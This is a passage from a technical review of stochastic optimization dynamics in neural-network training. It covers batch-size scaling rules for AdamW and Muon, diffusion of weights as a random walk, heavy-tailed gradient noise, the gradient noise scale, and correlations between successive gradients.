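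A rule that leaves the equation unchanged can still change the run. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) criticizes one such rule for RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum, because it changes the starting value of v relative to the noise. The effect should fade as v comes to depend less on its starting value, but it can matter early in the run.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin et al., 2025) extends the square-root rule to weight decay. In AdamW, it makes both η and λ proportional to √B, so ηλ is proportional to B and each example causes the same amount of decay at every batch size. The rotational diffusion rate at equilibrium, √(2ηλ) per root step, also stays constant per root example. In the paper's tests on language models, the best learning rate and weight decay both carried over to other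 batch sizes with this scaling, but not without it.

For Muon, Dang and colleagues derived two conflicting rules for scaling the learning rate η and momentum coefficient β with the batch size B. Matching a stochastic differential equation gives η ∝ B, with β raised to the power κ when the batch grows by a factor of κ. Minimizing a bound on how fast training converges gives η ∝ √B, with β fixed.

The diffusion rate explains the disagreement. Muon's steps have a fixed length, so if β is fixed too, the diffusion rate is proportional to η and the square-root rule keeps diffusion per example constant. Replacing β by β^κ makes successive steps less alike. For normalized momentum, quadrupling the batch lowers β from 0.9 to 0.66 and the factor (1 + β)/(1 − β) from 19 to 4.8. The learning rate must then roughly double again to compensate, which makes the rule linear. Muon's factor falls in nearly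 the same way. The table gives the multiplier for η that keeps diffusion per example constant when noise dominates, with SGD in the averaging convention.

| Optimizer | β fixed | β replaced by β^κ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | κ | κ |
| AdamW | √κ | √κ |
| Muon | √κ | about κ |

Dang and colleagues tested these and many other rules in networks that used Muon for weight matrices and AdamW for the remaining weights. They tried 216 combinations in language-model pretraining and 648 in image classification. For images, the best rule raised the learning rates by a factor of √κ and kept weight decay unchanged. For language, the best overall rule kept the learning rates unchanged and raised the weight decay of the matrices by a factor of κ. At batches of a million tokens or more, both theoretical rules did worse on language than changing nothing.

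The best overall rule for the language runs still makes ηλ proportional to B, so it preserves the rotational diffusion rate per example at equilibrium, but not the distance moved. The best overall rule for the image runs preserves neither the equilibrium turning rate nor the amount of decay per example. Dang and colleagues suggest that the image runs may have behaved differently because they were much closer to convergence. Both rules left β fixed.

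One proposed explanation for part of the difficulty is that noise doesn't dominate equally in every direction. Consider an optimizer that moves each weight by the sign of its momentum. If noise dominates, the sign is right only slightly more often than it is wrong, and this small advantage grows as √B, which gives the square-root rule. If the full gradient dominates, the sign is almost always right. A larger batch can hardly improve it, so η must grow in proportion to B to make up for taking fewer steps.

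To look for this effect in a language model, Dang and colleagues switched from batches of 128,000 tokens to batches 16 times larger and quadrupled the learning rate. The loss became higher than that of a run that kept the small batches. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions removed 35 to 59.5% of the gap in loss over the next 8% of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. The benefit disappeared near the end of training, when the learning rate was falling.

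### Noise that depends on the weights

A pollen granule in still water receives kicks of the same average strength in every direction and in every part of the glass. Gradient noise varies with direction and with the position of the weights, so the coefficient τ²/(2C) is only an average over directions and can change as the weights move.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calculates how diffusion changes during training in networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices. Such networks learn the components of their target one after another, from the largest to the smallest. The diffusion along a component rises while the network is learning it, peaks before the network has fully learned it, and then falls to zero, unless random errors in the training labels keep some diffusion going. An equation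 with this noise, which varies over time and between directions, matched SGD better than one with constant noise of equal strength in all directions.

The noise in SGD can vanish because it comes from the minibatch gradients themselves, not from an outside force. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, describe SGD as deterministic downhill steps on a loss surface that changes with each minibatch. If all these surfaces have a minimum at the same point, every minibatch gradient is zero there, and weights that reach it stop moving. A Brownian particle at the bottom of a bowl of water keeps moving because the water molecules continue to hit it.

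The surfaces can also differ in how sharply they curve. The noise then grows with the weights' distance from the minimum, as in Leen and Moody's linear filter. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* shows that this can make the variance of the weights grow without limit, even though the average gradient always pulls them back.

### Steps of finite size

SGD uses the gradient from the start of a step for the whole step, while the continuous equation updates the gradient continuously. Ignashin and colleagues argue that this difference can change whether the weights stay near a minimum.

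They calculate how the probability distribution of a weight changes in one step of SGD. The drift is proportional to η, as in the continuous equation. The next term, proportional to η², spreads the distribution out and contains the mean square of the minibatch gradient:

noise variance + (full gradient)²

The continuous equation contains only the noise variance, so it omits another term of the same order in η. That term is relatively small when noise dominates.

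This comparison somewhat overstates the difference between SGD and the continuous equation. On a straight slope with constant, normally distributed noise, the two produce exactly the same distribution after each step. The square of the full gradient is absent from the continuous equation's rate of change at any one moment, but it appears when we follow the equation for a whole step. The remaining difference comes from curvature, which makes the gradient change during the step.

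Ignashin and colleagues' example has such curvature. A single weight w has the minibatch loss Gw + ½Hw², in which G and H vary independently from batch to batch. The slope G has mean zero and variance d, and the curvature H has mean h and variance Γ. One step of SGD gives

w ← (1 − ηH)w − ηG

If w averages zero, each step multiplies its variance by (1 − ηh)² + η²Γ and adds η²d. The variance stays bounded only if the multiplier is below 1, which requires

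ηΓ < h(2 − ηh)

In the continuous equation, the variance stays bounded if ηΓ < 2h. Between this limit and SGD's stricter one, the equation predicts a bounded variance while SGD's variance grows exponentially.

For example, with h = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.5, the continuous equation predicts that the variance will settle at ηd/(2h − ηΓ) = 2d. In SGD the multiplier is 0.25 + 0.875 = 1.125, so the variance grows by at least 12.5% at every step. Over 100 steps, any initial variance grows about 130,000-fold.

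These numbers require large steps and curvature that varies widely between minibatches. At η = 0.01, the limits on Γ are 199 for SGD and 200 for the continuous equation, so very few values of Γ fall between them. If the curvature is the same for all minibatches, the continuous equation predicts a bounded variance at any learning rate, but SGD diverges once ηh exceeds 2.

Adding the square of the full gradient to the noise variance gives a modified continuous equation with the correct limit for this example. This correction fails on a straight slope without noise, where SGD moves steadily downhill but the modified equation would make the weight diffuse.

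Ignashin and colleagues also tested their theory on a language model with 6.6 million weights. They started 50 SGD runs from the same point and measured how far the runs spread apart in the 20 most sharply curved directions. They fitted one constant at η = 0.001 and kept it for η = 0.005 and 0.01. The discrete formula remained accurate, while the continuous one underestimated the spread by more and more as η increased. (In nearly flat directions, their theory predicts that the spread keeps growing.)

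They state that their results do not contradict the continuous equation in the limit of infinitely small steps. The diffusion rate doesn't depend on that limit, because the derivation of τ√n adds up discrete contributions. But the derivation leaves out curvature, which is where the discrete and continuous descriptions differ.

### Heavy-tailed noise

A root-mean-square length is also defined only if the mean square is finite. In 2019, Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban proposed that gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. SGD would then resemble a Lévy motion, in which occasional very large jumps account for much of the distance.

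The tail index p describes how common extreme values are. The chance of a value larger than x falls roughly as 1/xᵖ. If p is below 2, the variance is infinite, and the typical distance after n independent steps grows as n^(1/p) instead of √n. At p = 1.5, a thousand steps cover about 100 times the distance of one typical step, compared with about 32 times in an ordinary random walk.

Li and colleagues proved that the 2019 measurement method can classify normally distributed noise as heavy-tailed. Malladi and colleagues explain that the method is meant for single numbers and can give the wrong answer for vectors. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* goes further and argues that the noise has finite variance and is close to normal.

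Li and colleagues also replaced the gradient noise with normally distributed noise of the same covariance. An image classifier reached 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the artificial noise and 89.4% with ordinary SGD, but only 75.5% with the full gradient. Good accuracy therefore didn't require heavy-tailed noise, though this doesn't show that the noise in ordinary SGD had no heavy tails.

More recent measurements have mostly come from language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) finds heavy tails in a small GPT model but estimates the index with the disputed method. Its plots of the noise in individual weights also show more extreme values than a normal distribution would, and they are better evidence because they don't treat a vector as a single number. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports noise consistent with an index of about 1.5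 in a model with 70 million weights.

Heavier tails can also slow training. In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Zhang and Lin (2026) define p as the highest power of the noise's size guaranteed to have a finite mean, which is roughly the tail index. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of gradients Muon needs to shrink the full gradient to size ε grows as 1/ε⁴ when p = 2 and as 1/ε⁵ when p = 1.5. For large enough matrices, no method that uses only minibatch gradients can guarantee a better rate without further assumptions about the loss.

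Measurements can't establish that the noise's variance is infinite. A finite training set has a finite number of possible minibatches, so at any given weights the noise has a largest value and a finite variance. A heavy-tailed distribution can only describe the noise up to some size. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares gradient errors during fine-tuning with a model whose mean square is infinite, but keeps only simulated values within the same range as the real ones. Even a perfect match would not test the model beyond that range, where the extreme values make its mean square infinite.

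For SGD, an infinite mean square would make the diffusion rate infinite. The measured rate would still be finite, but it would grow with the number of gradients sampled, N, roughly as N^(1/p − 1/2), because larger samples contain larger extremes. Sampling a thousand times as many gradients would raise it about threefold at p = 1.5 and tenfold at p = 1.2. If the variance is finite, the measured rate settles as N grows, and the √n law holds on average even when the noise is far from normal.

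Heavy-tailed gradients are less of a problem for optimizers that limit their steps. Muon's steps have a fixed length, and the gradient part of one AdamW step with β = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 can't move a weight by more than about 7.3η, however large the gradients are. The update size therefore can't become infinite for either optimizer. AdamW's diffusion rate may still differ from η√C, because huge gradients make v fluctuate.

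## How a steady gradient or curvature defeats the random walk

The distance τ√n leaves out the full gradient, which doesn't average to zero. If the full gradient points the same way for many steps, the weights travel much farther than τ√n. If it keeps pulling them back towards a minimum, the distance soon stops growing. Either can happen even when nearly all of each minibatch gradient is noise.

### When the signal catches up with the noise

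Suppose that plain SGD takes n steps while the full gradient G stays the same. The full gradient moves the weights a distance of ηn‖G‖ in a straight line, and the noise adds a random walk. If N is the mean squared length of the noise in a minibatch gradient, the mean squared displacement is

η²(n²‖G‖² + nN)

The signal term grows as n² and the noise term only as n. They are equal after n* steps, where

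n* = N/‖G‖²

For a batch of B examples, N = S/B, where S is the value for a single example. The ratio S/‖G‖² is the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the batch size at which the noise and the full gradient have the same mean squared length. The crossover is therefore

n* = gradient noise scale / B

When the batch size is one tenth of the noise scale, the noise in each step has ten times the squared length of the signal, but the total distance moved due to the signal equals the typical distance due to the noise after only ten steps. The table gives typical distances for this case, in units of η‖G‖.

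| Steps | Signal alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 31.6 | 104.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,005 |

The diffusion exponent at n steps is 1 + n/(n + n*). It starts near 1, reaches 1.5 at the crossover, n = n*, and approaches 2, the value for motion in a straight line. Kosson and colleagues say that training with small batches looks "locally" like a random walk, and n* roughly measures how many steps that description holds for.

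Momentum multiplies the total contributions of signal and noise by the same factor, so over long spans it doesn't change n*. It does increase the share of signal in each step, because the signals in successive gradients add up while the noise partly cancels. In the example above, with β = 0.9, the signal in each step has a squared length of 100 and the noise only 53, so the signal is larger than the noise in each step even though it is smaller in each gradient.

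### Measurements of the noise scale

The mean squared length of a minibatch gradient is ‖G‖² + S/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes determines both ‖G‖² and S. If it is 17 for single examples and 3 for batches of eight, then S = 16, ‖G‖² = 1 and the noise scale, S/‖G‖², is 16 examples. When training runs on several processors, both measurements take almost no extra computation, because each processor already computes the gradient of its own small batch and averaging these gives the gradient of the large batch.

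Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, used this method in 433 training runs, all with AdamW. Their language models had 22 million to 1 billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. In well-tuned runs, the noise scale changed in much the same way over training whatever the batch size, and ended between 500,000 and 1 million tokens.

At the end of a run with batches of 131,072 tokens, n* is therefore about 4 to 8 steps. With batches of 524,288 tokens it is 1 or 2, and with 2,097,152 it is below 1, so the full gradient is larger than the noise even in a single minibatch. Earlier in training the noise scale was smaller, so the crossover came sooner. Image classifiers had noise scales of up to tens of thousands of images. With a noise scale of 20,000 images and a batch of 128, n* would be about 156 steps.

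The learning rate also affects the noise scale, which changed by nearly a factor of ten when Aach and colleagues raised the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 at a fixed batch size. A learning rate that is too low for the batch size inflates the noise scale, so a badly tuned run can look more like a random walk than a well-tuned one does.

These numbers weaken one argument for neglecting the full gradient, that most training uses batches well below the critical batch size. The critical batch size is the largest batch that still uses examples efficiently, and it equals the noise scale only under simplifying assumptions, such as equal curvature in every direction. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly. They continued training from saved checkpoints of the OLMo language models with increasingly large batches, and looked for the largest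 batch that did as well as the smaller ones after 2 billion tokens.

For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the critical batch size levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller. Even if the noise scale were about 41 documents, only 100 times smaller, n* would be 0.04 for a batch of 1,024 documents. So a batch can be well below the critical size and still have very little noise.

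Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale of language models was below the critical batch size, though by much less. They point out that Merrill and colleagues used a more lenient definition of the critical size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls the noise scale a useful intuition but not an exact estimator of the critical batch size. This is a problem for choosing a batch size, but it doesn't affect the formula for n*, which uses the noise scale itself.

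More seriously, both groups measured raw gradients, before AdamW divides them by √v. A few weights with large gradients can determine the raw noise scale, while AdamW gives every weight about equal influence. If n* were 4 to 8 for every weight, AdamW's root-mean-square update per weight would be 0.4 to 0.5 before multiplication by η. 苏剑林 reported 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to an n* of about 25 or more. The models and batch sizes differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but typical weights under AdamW may be noisier than the raw gradients suggest.

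### If the full gradient changes direction

The crossover comes at n* if the full gradient keeps the same direction. The random walk lasts longer only if the full gradient changes direction enough in fewer than about n* steps that its contributions begin to cancel.

Suppose it keeps one direction for k steps and then switches to an unrelated one. Each stretch adds k²‖G‖² to the mean squared displacement, or k‖G‖² per step (leaving out the factor η²), so the squared diffusion rate is

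τ² = η²N(1 + k/n*)

With n* = 10, the weights diffuse about 10% faster than noise alone would move them when k = 2, 41% faster when k = 10, and more than three times as fast when k = 100. The √n law still holds, but only over spans much longer than k. In the language models with batches of 131,072 tokens, noise alone would give a good estimate only if the full gradient changed direction every few steps.

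The weights of one small network instead kept a steady course. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained LeNet, an image classifier with about 137,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, by which point it classified every training image correctly. Over the next 20,000 steps, apart from the noise, the weights moved approximately in a straight line at constant speed. Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract this drift before they could study the fluctuations. They note that the drift varies more over longer periods.

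### A random walk in a bowl

A steady gradient can't last in a direction where the loss curves upwards, because the slope becomes gentler as the weights approach the minimum. Once they reach the minimum, the full gradient pulls them back towards it whenever they move away.

Suppose a single weight w has the loss hw²/2, which is a bowl of curvature h with its lowest point at zero. The full gradient is hw, and each minibatch adds independent noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ². Writing a for ηh, one step of plain SGD is

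w ← (1 − a)w − ηξ

Each step removes a fraction a of the weight's distance from the minimum and adds a random kick. The variance V of the weight settles where V = (1 − a)²V + η²σ², which gives

V = η²σ² / (a(2 − a))

The minibatch gradient hw + ξ then has a variance of h²V + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − a).

To find the autocorrelation, compare this gradient with the one k steps later. By then, (1 − a)ᵏ of the old weight remains, along with the old kick −ηξ, which has shrunk by a factor of (1 − a)^(k−1). The newer noise averages out, so the average product of the two gradients is

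h²(1 − a)ᵏV − hη(1 − a)^(k−1)σ² = −(1 − a)^(k−1) · aσ²/(2 − a)

Dividing by the variance of the gradient gives

ρₖ = −(a/2)(1 − a)^(k−1)

The powers of 1 − a add up to 1/a, so the correlations at all lags add up to −1/2. This makes the factor 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) exactly zero in the formula that computes the diffusion rate from the steps. The weight keeps moving at every step, but its long-run diffusion rate is zero.

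*On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion, 2020) shows that when the learning rate is small, the negative correlation comes from the full gradient opposing the effect of each kick, not from the weight bouncing from one side of the bowl to the other. Each kick displaces the weight, and the next full gradient pushes against that displacement, which makes a negative contribution to the correlation. The full gradients at two successive steps also make a positive contribution, because the weight has hardly moved between them and they usually point the same way. The negative contribution is about twice as large.

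The table compares the bowl at a = 0.01 with a free random walk. Distances are root-mean-square values, in units of the kick size ησ.

| Steps | Free random walk | In the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 |

For the first ten steps, a walk in the bowl covers almost the same distance as a free walk. Its distance then levels off at about 1/√a times the length of one kick, which a free walk would cover in 1/a = 100 steps. Weight decay limits distance in the same way, because it acts like a bowl of curvature λ centred on zero.

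A weight that starts high on the side of the bowl departs from the random walk in both ways. Pesme and colleagues derive its mean squared displacement, which at first has the n² and n terms of a steady gradient with noise and eventually levels off at a constant.

### Nearly orthogonal gradients do not prove diffusion

At a = 0.01, successive gradients in the bowl have a correlation of −0.005, which is hard to detect in a measurement. With a steady gradient and n* = 199, the correlation is +0.005. Successive gradients are practically orthogonal in both cases, but after 1,000 steps the typical distance is 10 kicks in the bowl and 78 with the steady gradient, compared with 32 for a true random walk.

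The weights may therefore not diffuse even if each gradient is nearly orthogonal to the previous one. To find out, we would need to either sum the correlations between gradients over all lags or measure directly how far the weights move.

Even the sign of such a small correlation is hard to determine. For a single weight, the random error in a correlation measured over n steps is about 1/√n. Reducing this error to 0.005 takes 40,000 steps, but the bowl stops the walk within a few hundred. Averaging over many weights reduces the error, although including weights in nearly flat directions also shrinks the average correlation.

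This difficulty affects an old method of deciding when to lower the learning rate. *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size* (2017) builds on a procedure by Pflug, which keeps a running average of the dot product of successive gradients. The average should be positive while SGD makes progress and negative once it is fluctuating around the minimum.

Pesme and colleagues proved that, for a bowl-shaped loss with symmetric noise, the sign of the average is little better than chance unless the average covers more than about 1/η² steps. But SGD stops making progress after only about 1/η steps. When they tried the test on a regression problem with 20 weights, it lowered the learning rate much too often, and the steps became so small that learning almost stopped.

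They proposed instead to lower the learning rate when the weights' distance from their position at the last reduction stops growing. In the image classifier ResNet-18, this distance kept growing noticeably until about epoch 150, although test accuracy had stopped improving around epoch 50. Lowering the learning rate at epoch 50 gave a worse final accuracy than waiting. The distance-based method lowered it at about epoch 140 and matched the accuracy of a hand-tuned schedule.

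### Flat directions and steep ones

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a network's loss, gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Near a minimum, the loss behaves roughly like a separate bowl along each direction.

Ignashin and colleagues used this picture to predict how far apart many SGD runs from the same starting point will spread. Let d be the variance of the gradient noise along a direction of curvature h. For small learning rates, the variance between runs along that direction is approximately

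η²dn, when n is much smaller than 1/(ηh)

ηd/(2h), when n is much larger than 1/(ηh)

The first line is a random walk and the second a confined one. With η = 0.001, a direction of curvature 10 confines the weights after a few hundred steps, while one of curvature 0.001 leaves them free for hundreds of thousands. (Where the loss curves downwards, the spread eventually grows exponentially.)

Ignashin and colleagues also observed that the noise variance d is roughly proportional to the curvature h. The variance of the weights then levels off at about the same value in all the steep directions, while the flat directions, where the weights can walk freely, have the least noise to move them. Each flat direction contributes little movement, but networks have a great many of them.

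Suppose that 90% of the noise's squared length lies in directions with a = 0.01 and the other 10% in perfectly flat ones. The weights initially diffuse at the rate expected from the gradients. After 10,000 steps, the confined directions have contributed about 90 units of squared distance and the flat ones 1,000. The weights are then about 33 units from their starting point, compared with 100 for a free walk, and almost all further spreading is along the flat directions.

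The first test used an image classifier with 386 weights, small enough for Ignashin and colleagues to compute its Hessian exactly. They trained it on handwritten digits, refined the weights with the full gradient, and started 1,000 SGD runs from the resulting point. Most curvatures were close to zero or slightly negative, and the largest was about 6. The variance kept growing along the flat directions and levelled off along the sharply curved ones, as predicted.

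The same separation appeared in a language model with 960 weights, whose largest curvature was about 217. The model only had to shift each letter of a Shakespeare text by one place in the alphabet. For both networks, the comparison was mainly of how the variance differed across directions, because the theory doesn't predict its overall size.

The 6.6-million-weight language model used to test the finite-step formula provides evidence only for confinement. Its 20 steepest directions had curvatures between 46.5 and 55.8. At η = 0.001, the variance along them approached its final level with a time constant of about 10 steps, close to the predicted 1/(2ηh). The final level was about the same in all 20 directions, but this is a weak test of whether noise is proportional to curvature, because equal noise in every direction would have made the level vary by only about 17%.

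This larger model was also poorly trained, with a validation loss of 6.63, or a perplexity of about 760. Its starting point was not a true minimum, and Ignashin and colleagues say directions of negative curvature kept them from testing diffusion directly. Their direct evidence for diffusion along flat directions therefore comes from networks with fewer than 1,000 weights.

All these runs drew each minibatch independently. Most training instead shuffles the examples and uses each one once per epoch. When Ignashin and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with shuffling, the variance between runs was much smaller, but their average path hardly changed.

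Kühn and Rosenow explain that if the weights change little during an epoch, the noise from all its minibatches adds up to nearly zero, because together they contain every example exactly once. A random walk along a flat direction therefore returns almost to its starting point at the end of each epoch. By their formula, the variance along such a direction levels off at the value a free random walk would reach in one sixth of an epoch. For LeNet, trained with 1,000 steps per epoch, this applied to directions with curvature below about 0.4. After they removed the drift, the measured variances in the 5,000 steepest directions agreed well with their theory both above and below that curvature.

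## Correlation between successive gradients in real training

Kosson and colleagues tested their random-walk assumptions on three real networks trained with AdamW at constant learning rates. Two were versions of ResNet-20, a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, one with normalization layers (η = 0.01, λ = 0.01) and one without (η = 0.002, λ = 0.01). The third was a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles (η = 0.0005, λ = 0.5).

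They followed individual weight vectors and measured two angles at each step. The angle between the new gradient and the momentum averages 90° if successive gradients are uncorrelated, because the momentum consists of recent gradients. The angle between the gradient and the weights averages 90° if, as the equilibrium formulas assume, new contributions are perpendicular to the existing weights.

| Network | Gradient and momentum | Gradient and weights | Predicted length and turning angle |
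|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 with normalization | close to 90° | close to 90° | close match after the initial phase |
| ResNet-20 without normalization | close to 90° | slightly off 90° | close match after the initial phase |
| GPT-2 | consistently above 90° | slightly but consistently above 90° | reasonable match |

In the normalized ResNet, the gradient of scale-invariant weights is always perpendicular to them, so its angle with the weights can't show whether successive gradients are independent. Its angle with the momentum is evidence, but only for the two filters that Kosson and colleagues show.

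In GPT-2, the gradient pointed slightly away from the weights. The optimizer steps against the gradient, so its steps lengthened the weights and cancelled part of the weight decay. By the formulas of Kosson and colleagues, cancelling 10% of the decay would make the weights 5% longer than predicted and slow their turning by 5%. The gradients divided by √v were slightly smaller than assumed in the formulas, which shortens the weights. The two effects on length partly offset each other, so a roughly correct prediction of length doesn't show that each assumption holds.

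Even a small angle between gradient and momentum matters. Let ρₖ be the correlation between gradients k steps apart, and let

S = βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + β³ρ₃ + …

Correlation between gradients multiplies AdamW's update size by √(1 + 2S) and its diffusion rate by √(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)). If β = 0.9 and the gradient is on average 96° from the momentum, a cosine of −0.1, then S is about −0.17 and the updates are almost a fifth shorter than the random-walk formula predicts. The diffusion rate falls by 21% if each gradient is correlated only with the one before it, and by more if it is also negatively correlated with older gradients.

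In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) found much stronger opposition in another GPT-2 of the same size. They trained it on web text for 5,000 steps, in batches of 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Their optimizer was a variant of Lion that fixes how far each neuron's weights turn per step. In the layer they show, the gradient pointed strongly against the momentum for most of training. On average, the old momentum cancelled about half of the new gradient's contribution to a step.

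S was therefore close to −0.5, an extreme value at which gradients of steady length would leave no momentum. At S = −0.4, the momentum would be 45% as long as in a random walk. The gradients in this layer were clearly not independent over the steps that momentum averages.

### Shuffled examples

Shuffling is one source of negative correlation. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient noise across all batches in an epoch adds up to zero, so positive noise in some direction in one batch makes negative noise more likely in the rest of the epoch.

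The four examples from earlier, with gradients 3, 1, 1 and −1, are now used one per batch. The full gradient is 1, so the noise is 2, 0, 0 and −2, with a variance of 2. Of the six possible pairs of batches, only the pair with noise 2 and −2 has a nonzero product, −4. The average product is −4/6, and dividing by the variance gives a correlation of −1/3.

The same argument works for any number M of equal batches. Let V be the variance of the noise and c the average product of the noise in two different batches. The square of the total noise contains M squares and M(M − 1) products, and it must be zero:

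MV + M(M − 1)c = 0

The correlation c/V is therefore −1/(M − 1).

During training, two batches h steps apart may belong to different epochs, and then their noise is uncorrelated if the program reshuffles the examples. They belong to the same epoch with probability (M − h)/M. Kühn and Rosenow combine the two results into a theorem for fixed weights, which gives the correlation at lags from 1 to M as

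ρₕ = −(M − h) / (M(M − 1))

With 1,000 batches per epoch, the correlation is −0.001 at lag 1, about −0.0005 at lag 500 and zero at lag 1,000. The correlations at all positive lags add up to −1/2, so the long-run diffusion rate due to noise is exactly zero. If a walk starts at the beginning of an epoch with M batches, its mean squared distance after n steps is n(M − n)/(M − 1) times the mean squared length of one step. After 500 of 1,000 steps, the typical distance is 15.8 step lengths, compared with 22.4 for independent steps, and after all 1,000 it is zero.

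Kühn and Rosenow looked for this correlation in LeNet, a small image classifier. They recorded the minibatch gradient and the full gradient for 20,000 steps, or 20 epochs, so they could calculate the noise exactly. In a single direction, random error would be about 0.007, seven times the predicted correlation, so they averaged over the 5,000 most sharply curved directions. The correlation was then visible and closely followed the theorem. The weights evidently changed little enough during an epoch for the theorem to hold approximately.

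In steep directions, the full gradient pulls the weights back long before an epoch ends, so the cancellation hardly matters. Kühn and Rosenow put the boundary between these and the flat directions, where it limits the variance, at a curvature of

3(1 − β) / (ηM)

For LeNet, with β = 0.9, η = 0.0007 and M = 1,000, this threshold curvature is about 0.43. The variance of the weights was roughly proportional to the curvature below the threshold and about the same in all directions above it. Each flat direction adds little to the loss, but there are so many that their smaller variance matters. Kühn and Rosenow calculated that the loss fluctuates 62% less than it would if the weights varied equally in all 5,000 directions. They found similar results in a ResNet. Changing how they drew the examples changed the results considerably, as expected if sampling is the cause.

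Shuffling doesn't cancel a steady full gradient, so LeNet's weights still drifted from epoch to epoch.

Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so there are no repeated passes in which the noise cancels. The noise in a single pass would still sum to zero if the weights stayed fixed, but they change far too much for that. We can instead treat the text as a random sample from a much larger body of writing, and measure noise relative to the average gradient over that larger body. Each fresh batch then has independent noise, so any negative correlations in language models trained on fresh data must have another cause.

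### Oscillation in steep directions

With a large learning rate, the weights overshoot in the steepest directions. In a bowl of curvature h without noise, each step of plain SGD multiplies both the weight and the gradient by 1 − a, where a = ηh. At a = 0.1, successive gradients point the same way and slowly shrink. At a = 1.9, the weight lands on the opposite side of the bowl after every step, and each gradient is −0.9 times the previous one. If a exceeds 2, the swings grow.

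With noise, the correlation at lag k is −(a/2)(1 − a)^(k−1), as in the confined walk. At a = 1.8, the first three correlations are −0.90, +0.72 and −0.58. The correlations alternate in sign, but their sum over all lags is still −1/2, so the oscillation makes individual steps longer without making the weights move steadily farther from where they started.

A quadratic bowl only roughly approximates a network's loss, but it can work well for a while. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) approximated the loss of a 150-million-weight language model this way around points along its training path. The approximations predicted the course of training over windows of up to 10% of the run.

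Training often leads the weights into the oscillating range by itself. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that under full-batch gradient descent the largest curvature rises until a reaches about 2, and a then stays near 2. This regime is called the edge of stability. For Adam, the relevant curvature is the curvature after dividing by √v, and momentum of 0.9 raises the limit on a from 2 to 38.

In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Fong and Yang (2026) explain why Adam tends to stay near its limit. Above the limit, the swings and the gradients grow. This raises v, which shortens the steps and damps the swings. Below the limit, the gradients shrink, v falls and the steps lengthen again. They prove versions of this feedback for simple loss functions and measure its effects in real networks with full-batch gradients.

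In a ResNet and a vision transformer with β = 0.9, the median cosine was about −0.97 between consecutive gradients and about +0.9 between gradients two steps apart. The positive value at lag 2 distinguishes oscillation from a gentle pull towards a minimum, because such a pull makes the correlation negative at both lags.

Fong and Yang also trained GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, on 64 fixed sequences of text. To see how noise affects the reversals, they drew random subsets of these sequences at each step. The table gives the median cosine between consecutive minibatch gradients. (The runs without momentum used β₂ = 0.95, and those with momentum used 0.999.)

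| Sequences per step | Without momentum | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (full batch) | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| 32 | −0.95 | +0.03 |
| 16 | −0.75 | +0.24 |
| 8 | −0.36 | +0.17 |

The reversals weaken gradually as the batch shrinks in training without momentum, but disappear as soon as the batch is halved in training with momentum. They also depend on β₂. In full-batch runs with β = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a common setting for language models, the median cosine stayed between −0.01 and +0.12. So cosines near −1 are typical of full-batch training under some settings, but not of language-model training in general.

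Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, measured more realistic runs. They trained a 130-million-weight language model on 5.2 billion tokens of web text, using Muon without momentum for the weight matrices and AdamW for the other weights. The median cosine between consecutive Muon updates ranged from −0.048 to −0.032 across four learning rates. Shuffling cannot explain the negative sign, because they drew the text at random with replacement. Even a single shuffled pass of the same length, about 40,000 steps, would give a correlation of only −0.000025.

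To find the cause, Chen and colleagues compared moving weights with frozen ones in a much smaller transformer. They froze its weights at 15 points in training and computed Muon updates for 16 independent batches at each point. The average cosine between these updates was positive, from 0.017 to 0.119. Only sampling error could make it negative, because for independent batches it equals the squared length of the average update direction. But between consecutive steps of actual training, the average cosine was about −0.03, and more than 99% of the pairs had a negative cosine. The batches were independent in both cases, so the cosine must be negative because the weights moved between steps.

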